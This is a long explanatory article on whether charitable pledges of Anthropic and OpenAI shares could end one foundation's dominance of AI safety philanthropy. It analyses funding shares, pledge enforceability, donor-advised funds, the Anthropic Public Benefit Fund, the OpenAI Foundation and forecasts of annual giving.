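# Whether wealth from AI-company equity will end single-funder dominance of AI safety

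## How AI safety came to depend on one funder

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Some people in the field work at AI companies. Others work at nonprofits, university groups and think tanks that depend on donations. For about a decade, most of those donations have come from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates possible grants and recommends them to the foundation.

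A dominant funder is one so large that most organisations in its field could not replace its money if it left. Good Ventures has held that position in AI safety almost since the field first had significant funding. Donors have now pledged very large shareholdings in the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI to charity, which could bring in funders as large as Good Ventures or larger. Whether they would end its dominance depends partly on how heavily the field relies on its money.

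### What the donations pay for

Some of the money funds technical research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, works on AI control, meaning safety measures that still hold when a model tries to defeat them. Some funds evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Percy Liang at Stanford University created Cybench, which testers use to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks before its release. Policy researchers at think tanks such as RAND study how to keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with expert mentors, bring new people into the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. These examples come from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), a post asking wealthy donors to fund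 the field.

When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that AI safety needs charitable funding because companies and governments have too little incentive to pay for it. A company that builds a more capable model is rewarded at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. Governments have a milder version of the same problem, since even a large country captures only a small part of the worldwide benefit of the research it funds. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments also move slowly and that their AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Berger also doubts that companies should regulate themselves, and on that view outsiders would still be needed even if companies spent generously on safety.

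Early figures partly support the claim that nobody else would pay for AI safety, though it describes 2015 much better than the years since 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, put the combined cost of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, at about $32 million a year. Academic research added perhaps $11 million in 2023, nearly all of it through one programme of the US National Science Foundation, and Coefficient Giving had supplied a quarter of that programme's money. But in April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety that year.

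### An early backer that stayed

Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011 and chose not to hire foundation staff. They partnered with GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do per dollar. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that the couple always intended the research for other donors as well. The joint project, which grew into Coefficient Giving, became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

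It began funding AI safety in 2015, when hardly any other philanthropist took the subject seriously. *An Overview* cites an estimate that the entire field spent about $9 million in 2017. Berger, who had joined to work on global health and was sceptical at first, described the reasoning to Smith as a bet on an unlikely outcome with enormous stakes. The early grants were small. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000, in 2019, to a student side project that later became MATS and whose first cohort had five fellows. The funder became dominant, without needing to plan it, because it started first and kept giving. Its one similarly ambitious rival, the FTX Future Fund, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

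When it changed its name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving also turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can support. By then it had built a team of ten to advise donors other than Good Ventures, but Good Ventures still supplied most of the money. Other donors gave a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed across all causes in 2025. In May 2026 its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which aimed to recruit colleagues, that they expected about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures alone.

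### How large the share is

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. On these figures, Coefficient Giving will commit more to AI safety in 2026 than in all previous years combined. It is increasing its spending partly because it expects wealth from AI-company equity to bring in other donors, and it wants organisations to have grown enough by then to use the money well.

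Published totals for Coefficient Giving's lifetime grants, which cover global health, animal welfare and everything else it funds, differ mainly because they were published at different times. Its homepage still listed "over $5 billion" in June 2026, and Smith reported $7 billion in September. By mid-November its press page listed $8 billion, in more than 6,000 grants since 2014, which is the figure to use. The homepage was probably out of date, since Coefficient Giving expected to give only $2 billion in all of 2026. About half of that was a one-off allocation to GiveWell's recommended health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

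Its share of AI safety philanthropy is harder to pin down. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders from 2026, has the best side-by-side figures, many of them its compiler's guesses from public information. The largest funders in it are these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
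| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

When the smaller funds are counted, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of 2025 funding and about 56% of the funding the field expects in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because the Longview entry doubles a half-year's growth and the OpenAI Foundation entry extrapolates from $130 million of grants already announced. If both funders gave half the amounts in the table, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 67%. The table also overstates Coefficient Giving's share by omitting some donors, including the Future of Life Institute, which received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021.

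Earlier estimates disagree more sharply. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Benjamin Todd (2024) estimated that Good Ventures provided over half of the philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving, however, estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was some 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The two figures probably cover different things. Policy grants are not mentioned as part of the $168 million, and the total may include work that Todd would not count. The share is too uncertain to quote to the nearest percent, but most of the evidence is consistent with a single funder providing more than half of the money in 2025.

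### The next funders down

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was for years the second source of funding. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of outside evaluators to score each applicant and then combines their scores. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in 2025, nearly $10 million of which depended on recipients raising matching money elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the amount that went to AI work at about $29 million. The fund planned $20 million to $40 million for 2026, so its giving is staying roughly level while the field grows rapidly.

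Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors, has overtaken it. One of Longview's own funds, the *Frontier AI Fund*, paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. But Longview is not wholly separate from Coefficient Giving, the larger funder, whose grant records show $16 million of general support to Longview in October 2024. Pooled funds, a tier below, collect money from many donors and make small grants quickly. The best known, the Long-Term Future Fund, made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, and its successor starts with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. By comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $35 million about every three days in August 2026.

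### What dominance costs and what it buys

Coefficient Giving has itself made many of the arguments against its dominance of AI safety funding. In its October 2025 post, it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asked other funders to correct its blind spots and make new bets. It said, for example, that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable models had raised the returns to technical safety research, while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small multi-donor fund, was already paying for such work. Good Ventures also declines some opportunities that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, including certain conservative groups that work on AI policy.

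The post also solicits donors and includes a contact address for anyone ready to give $250,000 a year. It gives no calculation for its estimate that outside donors can typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The admission of slowness deserves more trust than that estimate because it is unflattering.

Part of the argument depends on fungibility, the degree to which a gift to one organisation frees another funder's money for other uses. A dollar is equally useful to a charity that delivers a service whoever gives it, but in policy work the donor's identity matters. A right-of-centre think tank benefits from donors its audience will recognise as right of centre, and a European group from European donors, so Good Ventures cannot simply replace them. Many grantees also want only a minority of their budget from any one source, so a dollar from a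 new donor lets them accept roughly a dollar more from Good Ventures.

For most grantees, that wish is still some way off. Todd wrote in 2024 that organisations which could get Good Ventures money often got 80% of their funding from it. Such an organisation can lose most of its budget if one funder changes its mind. Its staff also have a reason to keep quiet about the funder's mistakes, although the evidence for this is more about incentives than recorded examples. Open complaints tend to come from groups with no grant to lose. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests, though her accusation does not prove that motive. Transformer reported it in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which names Coefficient Giving as Transformer's own primary funder, so at least one grantee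 was willing to publish the accusation.

A single specialist funder also has advantages. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and sees private information about how they turned out. It can also move fast. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. A field with one main funder also avoids much duplicated work, since an organisation makes its case once and one team checks it.

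When one funder dominates, its staffing problems affect the whole field. According to the May 2026 recruiting post, each grantmaker Coefficient Giving failed to hire would usually leave millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. A commenter who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund objected that five well-known organisations could each use another $10 million straight away. The reply was that some good groups were trying to diversify their funding and found other money scarcer, while others were waiting in a queue that nobody had time to clear.

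### Three tests of an end to dominance

"Ending dominance" can mean several things, and new money could achieve one without the others. The simplest test is whether any one funder supplies more than half of the funding. Coefficient Giving did in 2025 and probably still does in 2026, but the 2026 estimate depends on two uncertain forecasts, so its margin could be wider or disappear.

A decision test counts the people or bodies that judge grants for themselves and have the power to pay for them. This count can differ greatly from the number of donors, because intermediaries (advisers, pooled funds and regrantors) choose grants on behalf of others. Ten new billionaires who all followed one adviser would greatly change the result of the share test but add at most one decision-maker. Tallinn's fund, by contrast, has one donor and a dozen evaluators, though Tallinn decides how far to defer to each.

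The refusal test, which is whether an organisation that the largest funder turns away can live on the others, comes closest to the definition of a dominant funder. In 2024 Todd guessed that groups in the categories Good Ventures had stopped funding could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic capital, and estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, is one example. Coefficient Giving gave it $4 million in April 2023 but was no longer funding it by December 2024. Tallinn's fund gave the center and its political arm a total of $2.7 million in the 2024 round, and recommended about $1.1 million in 2025. The center always had other income too, but this second source had shrunk by more than half within a year of Todd naming the center as a group that could use more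 funding.

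## Who holds the AI-company shares promised to charity

The money that could end Good Ventures' dominance is mostly in Anthropic and OpenAI shares. The pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders alone is worth $112 billion at the company's listing price, fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has granted to all causes since 2014. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, reported $167 billion of assets for 2025. Some donors have given away shares irrevocably, while others have only said they intend to give and can still change their minds.

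Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 on November 23. Everything promised at Anthropic is in stock, so its value changes daily. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, calculated that the company's own charitable fund, its staff's pledges and the shares it adds to those pledges are together worth $136 billion at the $83 listing price and $144 billion at the November 23 close. The co-founders' pledge brings the total at the listing price to about $248 billion.

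These are paper values. The promised stock is roughly three billion shares, three times as many as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking offering. If charities sold that many shares, they would probably push the price down, and Anthropic lists sales by recipients of its founders' gifts as a risk to investors.

### The co-founders' pledge

Anthropic's co-founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. They pledged to donate 80% of their equity holdings when they started the company, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). People sometimes describe this as 80% of their wealth, which would also include cash and other investments. The difference is probably small for now because their Anthropic stock is so valuable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding,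 Filings Show*, reports that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing for about $280 million and kept between 237 million and 242 million shares.

Those holdings are consistent with the $112 billion figure in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Seven stakes of that size contain about 1.66 to 1.69 billion shares, and four-fifths of them would be worth $110 billion to $112.5 billion at $83 each. Less than a month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge at the latest private share price. The founders still promised 80%, so the extra $32 billion came entirely from the higher price.

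Each founder chooses how much to give, when and to whom. In its listing documents, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and states that they create no legal obligation. It told investors that the founders' personal circumstances, their taxes and market conditions would affect the gifts. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, usually when the charity has relied on it, for instance by starting construction on a building. But the founders have not publicly named the charities that will receive the money, so it is hard to see who could sue.

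The founders may still give the money away. Lawyers have good reason to disclaim a pledge in a prospectus, because investors or charities might otherwise try to hold the company to it. The founders also made their promise years before they could sell shares on a stock market. Kaplan has recalled that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students sharing a car, discussed how to find the charitable causes that do the most good. But these accounts come from people who benefit from looking generous, and a large transfer of shares to a charity would be better evidence.

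One large gift may come soon, although a lock-up, a ban on selling after a listing, still covers most of the founders' shares for up to a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that within weeks a co-founder would give to Trump Accounts, a federal scheme of investment accounts for children, but he named neither the founder nor the amount. The founders have left so much open that it is unclear whether the gift would count towards the 80%.

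### The employee match

Anthropic's staff have a stronger incentive to give, because the company adds its own shares to those they donate to charity. For staff who joined by 2024, it adds three shares for each one given, on gifts of up to half their holding. For later hires, it adds one share for each one given, on gifts of up to a quarter of their holding. About half of the staff take part. The founders are reportedly ineligible.

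If an employee with shares worth *V* gives a fraction *g* and the company matches the gift *m* to 1, charity receives *gV*(1 + *m*). Suppose an early employee has $10 million of stock and gives half. Anthropic adds $15 million to the employee's $5 million, so the employee can direct $20 million to charity, twice the value of the original holding. A later hire who gives a quarter of the same holding contributes $2.5 million, which the company matches 1 to 1. That employee can direct $5 million, half the value of the original holding.

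This difference concentrates the staff's giving among people who joined when Anthropic was much smaller. TechCrunch, whose estimate Canelakes uses, put staff pledges at about $23 billion and the resulting match at roughly $53 billion, at a share price of $95. Those figures are consistent if $15 billion of the pledged stock earns the 3:1 match and $8 billion earns the 1:1 match. On that split, staff who joined by 2024 would direct $60 billion of the $76 billion total.

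The shares go into a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a charity. The gift is irrevocable, and the charity becomes the shares' legal owner. The donor can take a tax deduction immediately, within yearly limits tied to income, and can later recommend grants, which the charity almost always approves. The charity can sell appreciated stock without paying capital gains tax. It cannot return the money to the donor or use it for election campaigns or grants to individuals.

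A transfer to a DAF therefore commits the money to charity, but not to any cause or date. An employee who cares about AI safety today may decide in five years to fund malaria nets instead, or may leave the account untouched, since DAFs have no annual payout requirement. DAFs can easily fund a safety research laboratory registered as a charity, but a political advocacy group will usually need money from elsewhere.

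A pledge becomes irrevocable in this sense only when the donor transfers the shares. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Much of the $23 billion has therefore probably not reached a DAF yet.

Anthropic's accounts show how much of the match has gone through so far. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, drew attention to a large non-cash expense for donations in figures the company had shared with prospective investors. Press reports put the charitable contributions for 2025 at $540 million. The company's S-1, the registration document it filed before listing, gives almost the same number, $541 million of expenses for the match, or about 4% of operating expenses, in a passage quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The expense rose to $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of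 operating expenses, according to the final prospectus as reported in 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026). Anthropic pays in new shares, which reduces the fraction of the company that other shareholders own.

The $2.6 billion in the accounts is far below TechCrunch's $53 billion, partly because the share price was much lower when Anthropic recorded some of the expense. The company also seems to have issued only a small part of the match. It issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter of 2026 and another 28 million after September. Together these are worth $4.9 billion at the listing price and make up about a tenth of the shares in TechCrunch's estimate, though any shares issued at other times would raise that proportion. The $53 billion is best understood as what Anthropic would contribute at a share price of $95 if staff honoured every pledge.

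### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

More recently, on October 18, 2026, Anthropic itself announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and promised it 5% of the company's shares. The company has since contributed 846,840,960 shares, worth $70.3 billion at the listing price. The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, but they generally turn into ordinary voting stock once an unrelated buyer or charity receives them.

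The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic chose this form over a registered charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It suggested that the fund might help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The LLC form also frees the fund from rules that bind charities, so it has no minimum payout and may support people or businesses that a charity could not. Anthropic has announced no timetable for distributions.

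Anthropic promised in the October announcement that no company stock held by the fund will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country, but Token Runner found that the S-1 did not repeat the promise. The promise also does not restrict Anthropic's other money. In 2026 the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

#### Stockholder approval

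Anthropic made the original 5% commitment conditional on stockholder approval. Eight days later, its S-1 reported the contribution as complete but did not mention a vote. Token Runner could not establish whether one took place. Stockholders may have consented in writing, as owners of unlisted companies often do, or Anthropic may have concluded that it did not need their approval. The final prospectus also reports that the fund has the shares, so the missing record of a vote no longer seems to be an obstacle to the gift.

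#### How the fund can grow

The board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The October 18 announcement didn't give a starting price, but the S-1 set it at the listing price, which was $83. The first three milestones are therefore $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. Token Runner calculates that reaching all three could raise the fund's stake in the company to roughly 11%.

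The closing price must exceed the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average close over the ten days before the contribution must also exceed it. On November 23, the stock still had to rise 42% to reach the first milestone and then stay above it for more than four months.

The listing valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so contributing an additional 2% would add about 360 million to the fund. At $124.50 a share, the enlarged fund would be worth about $150 billion, more than twice its value at the listing price. But the board decides each time whether to contribute anything, so the fund may not receive the extra shares.

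#### Who directs it

For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chose a majority of the board's members. The founders have a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust.

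Once the board approves a governance structure for the fund, decisions will pass to its managers. The initial four are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Clark and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Three of the seven founders who made the pledge would therefore hold three of the four votes over the company's fund.

Outsiders have little assurance that the shares will stay in the fund. A charity cannot give its assets back to the company that founded it, but Anthropic owns this fund outright and has not yet published any rule that would stop it from taking the shares back. Anthropic does not treat the 5% as outstanding while its subsidiary holds it, so for accounting purposes the shares have not left the company. Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. An irrevocable commitment to outside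 recipients would make the gift much more secure.

### Whether the Anthropic promises add up to a fifth

Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledge, and the staff's pledges and match will together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. It has not published a breakdown, but the known holdings allow an estimate. If 846.8 million shares were 5% of the company in June 2026, it had about 16.9 billion shares in total. The founders' 80% pledge comes to about 1.34 billion shares, or just under 8% of the company. Adding the fund brings the total to about 13%.

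Staff and the match would have to supply the other 7%, or about 1.2 billion shares worth $100 billion at the listing price. TechCrunch's estimate implies only 800 million shares, worth $66 billion, and would bring the total to between 17% and 18%. Anthropic may have rounded up, or it may count pledges that TechCrunch missed. A range of $66 billion to $100 billion for the staff pool is safer than either figure alone.

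### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

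The $167 billion in the foundation's filing for 2025 is consistent with a stake of that size. If nearly all of it was OpenAI stock, the whole company would have been worth about $640 billion. OpenAI's shares had no public market price at the time, so this estimate is less certain than one based on Anthropic's daily trading.

Because the foundation is a charity, its assets have firmer legal protection than the Anthropic fund's. Its directors may not hand them to private owners, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charitable assets, can sue to prevent it. Both offices negotiated conditions before allowing the 2025 restructuring. Among the Anthropic pools, only the shares already in DAFs have comparable protection.

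The foundation's promise to spend $25 billion is weaker. OpenAI announced it with the restructuring and gave no deadline. The money is meant for work on health and on resilience to AI's risks, and equals about 15% of the foundation's reported assets for 2025. The directors could slow the spending or change its aims, as long as the money still served the foundation's charitable purposes. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, but OpenAI's nonprofit has traditionally filed as a public charity, and the rule doesn't apply to public charities.

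The foundation can also appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. This power comes from special governance rights rather than from its 26% stake, so selling some shares to pay for grants need not weaken its control. The two boards started with almost the same members, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. This overlap creates a conflict of interest, because directors who consider how much stock the foundation should sell also oversee the company whose share price a large sale could lower. Safety measures that cost OpenAI revenue could also reduce the value of the foundation's assets.

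In a paper described by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, counted only three companies that let a guardian of their mission override investors, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried argues that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not solve the underlying problem. His criticism concerns the company's governance and does not weaken the legal duty to use the foundation's assets for charity.

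### OpenAI staff and early investors

Much less is known about giving by OpenAI's employees. They hold a lot of stock, and in October 2025 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of it in a sale the company arranged. Nobody has published how much of the proceeds went to charity. OpenAI is not known to run a match like Anthropic's, so its staff have less financial reason to give shares. In 2024 Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very wealthy people to donate at least half their fortunes. The pledge has no legal force, and he received no OpenAI shares in the 2025 restructuring.

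Some early investors' shares may already belong to charity. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, its first investors included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Any stake the foundation still owns must serve charitable purposes. At Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn led the first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was also an early investor. Both were major funders of AI safety long before the listing, so gains on their shares could enlarge existing sources of money without adding a new one.

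Creditors can claim wealth that a donor has promised to charity but still owns, as happened with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX bought nearly 8% of Anthropic for $500 million, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to donate almost all of his fortune. After the exchange collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to repay creditors. If FTX had given the shares to an independent charity years earlier, creditors would have had a much harder time recovering them.

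### How the pools compare

The Anthropic values below use the $83 listing price.

| Pool | Approximate size | Who decides | How binding | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders | $112 billion | Each founder | Revocable, with no legal force | None announced |
| Anthropic staff and employee match | $66 billion to $100 billion | Each participating employee | Irrevocable once shares are in a DAF | Charitable grants only; no election campaigns or grants to individuals |
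| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic's board, later four named managers | Contributed, but to a company Anthropic owns | No lobbying or political giving, by Anthropic's own promise |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion in its 2025 filing | The foundation's board | Assets legally charitable; $25 billion plan open to revision | Charitable purposes only |
| OpenAI staff and early investors | Unknown | Individual holders | Mostly no public pledge | Depends on the holder |

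## Forecasts of how much will be given, and how fast

Donors have promised stock worth several hundred billion dollars to charity, but charities can spend only what donors grant in a given year. Forecasts of annual grants range from $90 million to about $100 billion. They differ partly because people made them at different times, and Anthropic's value rose twenty-five-fold in under two years. They also rest on different assumptions about how much of their stock donors will give and how quickly. These totals cover every cause, from malaria to AI safety.

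### From share price to yearly giving

A forecast of yearly donations, *D*, multiplies five factors:

*D* = *V* × *h* × *p* × *k* × *r*

- *V* is the value of the company. Anthropic's changes with every trade, while OpenAI's comes from occasional private share sales.
- *h* is the fraction of the company that the donors hold. Listing documents give this precisely for Anthropic's founders and only roughly for its staff.
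- *p* is the fraction of that holding they have pledged, which is 80% for the founders.
- *k* is the fraction of the pledge they keep. For shares already in a DAF it is close to 1. For a revocable promise, the best evidence is how earlier donors behaved.
- *r* is the payout rate, the share of the charitable pool that donors grant in a year. The legal minimum is about 5% for private foundations and zero for DAFs.

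The first two factors must use the same share count. Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares promised but not yet issued, such as those behind staff stock options. The seven founders hold a little over 9% on that count. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports 13.4 billion shares already issued, of which the founders hold about 12.5%. Multiplying that higher percentage by the fully diluted valuation would put their pledge at $150 billion instead of $112 billion.

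Changes in company value have affected these forecasts more than anything else. In early 2025, Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at $1.2 billion or more, so an 80% pledge by all seven would have been worth about $7 billion. By January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported the pledge, the Forbes estimate had risen to $3.7 billion each, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. At the November listing, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

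The table below shows how much the founders' pledge would produce in a year at that price, and how much if they fulfilled only half of the pledge or the shares lost half their value.

| Assumption | 5% payout rate | 10% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pledge kept, shares at $83 | $5.6 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Half the pledge kept, shares at $83 | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Whole pledge kept, shares at $41.50 | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
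| Half the pledge kept, shares at $41.50 | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |

Even $1.4 billion would be about 70% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to all causes in 2026. But a fall in the share price could also reduce the fraction of the pledge that the founders fulfill, because a founder whose fortune has just halved has more reason to postpone a gift. The bottom row is therefore more likely than it would be if the two were independent.

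The table also covers only the first year. If a pool pays out 10% a year and its investments earn nothing, both the pool and its yearly grants shrink to about a third of their original size in a decade. The grants could stay the same indefinitely if the investments grew by 10% a year.

### The $37 billion forecast

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay published in May. Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools:

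| Pool | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic founders | 80% of 13% of $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic staff | An earlier estimate, adjusted for the higher valuation | $60 billion |

The total is $370 billion, which at a 10% payout rate gives $37 billion a year. She gets her higher figure, about $100 billion a year, by assuming that both companies double in value and that donors aim to spend 15% because they are especially worried about the arrival of powerful AI.

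Ransohoff's 13% for the founders was probably too high. Their stake was closer to 9% or 10% on a fully diluted basis, which would have made their pledge worth $65 billion to $75 billion in May. Her staff figure was cautious, since the estimate she started from would have grown to between $51 billion and $103 billion at the new valuation. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the payout rate, which she chose as a reasonable target. People who repeat her $37 billion figure often leave out that it is what donors would *like* to spend if they could find good enough projects. She warned that they might spend much less.

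In Ransohoff's forecast, the OpenAI Foundation would have to supply $22 billion of the $37 billion given each year. In July 2026 Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, said that the foundation had promised to give away $1 billion by the end of the year, which is 0.6% of the assets it reported for 2025. Its entire $25 billion spending plan would last little more than a year at the forecast rate.

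Reich was speaking at a public discussion with Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, which the magazine Asterisk later printed as *What should we do about all this AI money?* In it, Berger puts the pools at perhaps $400 billion and calls a 10% payout rate "not a crazy assumption". That gives $40 billion a year, which Berger told Smith is four or five times the annual spending of the Gates Foundation, the largest philanthropic spender in the United States. It would still add less than 10% to total American charitable giving of around $600 billion a year.

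Berger also stressed that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than readers might assume from a single number, particularly in the early years. Both the valuation and the payout rate are uncertain, and donors have never tried to increase their giving so much at once. His $40 billion figure is best read as Ransohoff's calculation with a slightly larger pool, so it is not independent evidence that the money will arrive.

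A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, then described $50 billion a year as "fairly conservative". Ransohoff had used that round number to illustrate how many organisations such a sum could support. The figure is not conservative, since it is a third higher than her own base case.

With later figures, Ransohoff's three pools total between $345 billion and $379 billion. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist when she wrote, adds another $70 billion. The three pools are about as large as she thought, so the main question is how quickly they will pay out.

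### Forecasts that were far too low

In January 2025 Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, akrolsmir, in *akrolsmir's shortform*, estimated how much of that value might reach charity. The estimate supposed that founders and staff owned 30% of the company and that half of their stock had vested, meaning they had earned the right to keep it. A fifth of employees would then give away a fifth of their shares over four years:

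$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = $90 million a year

The employee match would raise this to $180 million if Anthropic added one share for each share donated, or $360 million if it added three. One person replied that the assumptions about staff were "very optimistic" and predicted that most of the money would depend on the founders. The founders' pledge is now about five times the size of their employees' own pledges, which fits that prediction well.

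Ransohoff forecast $37 billion a year in giving, including $15 billion from Anthropic's founders and staff. That $15 billion is 167 times akrolsmir's earlier estimate of $90 million. Anthropic's value rose 15-fold between the two forecasts. Ransohoff also expected about 17% of the company to go to charity, compared with 0.6% in akrolsmir's estimate, a 28-fold difference. Her assumption of slower giving, 10% a year instead of 25%, offsets part of the gap. The earlier estimate was therefore too low mainly because akrolsmir treated the founders like ordinary employees who might donate a little, though the company's growth was also a smaller factor.

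akrolsmir offered an even-odds bet that people would donate more than $400 million of Anthropic stock within four years, excluding the company's match. Anthropic's accounts show $2.6 billion of match expenses. The company gives at most three matching shares for each one donated, so staff contributed at least $880 million if Anthropic books the expense when a gift goes through. They would have passed the bet's threshold in under two years, although some of that stock is probably still in donor-advised funds.

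The same accounts are also evidence against another forum commenter's guess that staff would give $250 million to $1 billion in total. The commenter reasoned from surveys showing that people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate typically give about 5% of their income. Their giving is a poor guide to what staff will give, because few of them were offered three extra shares for every share they gave.

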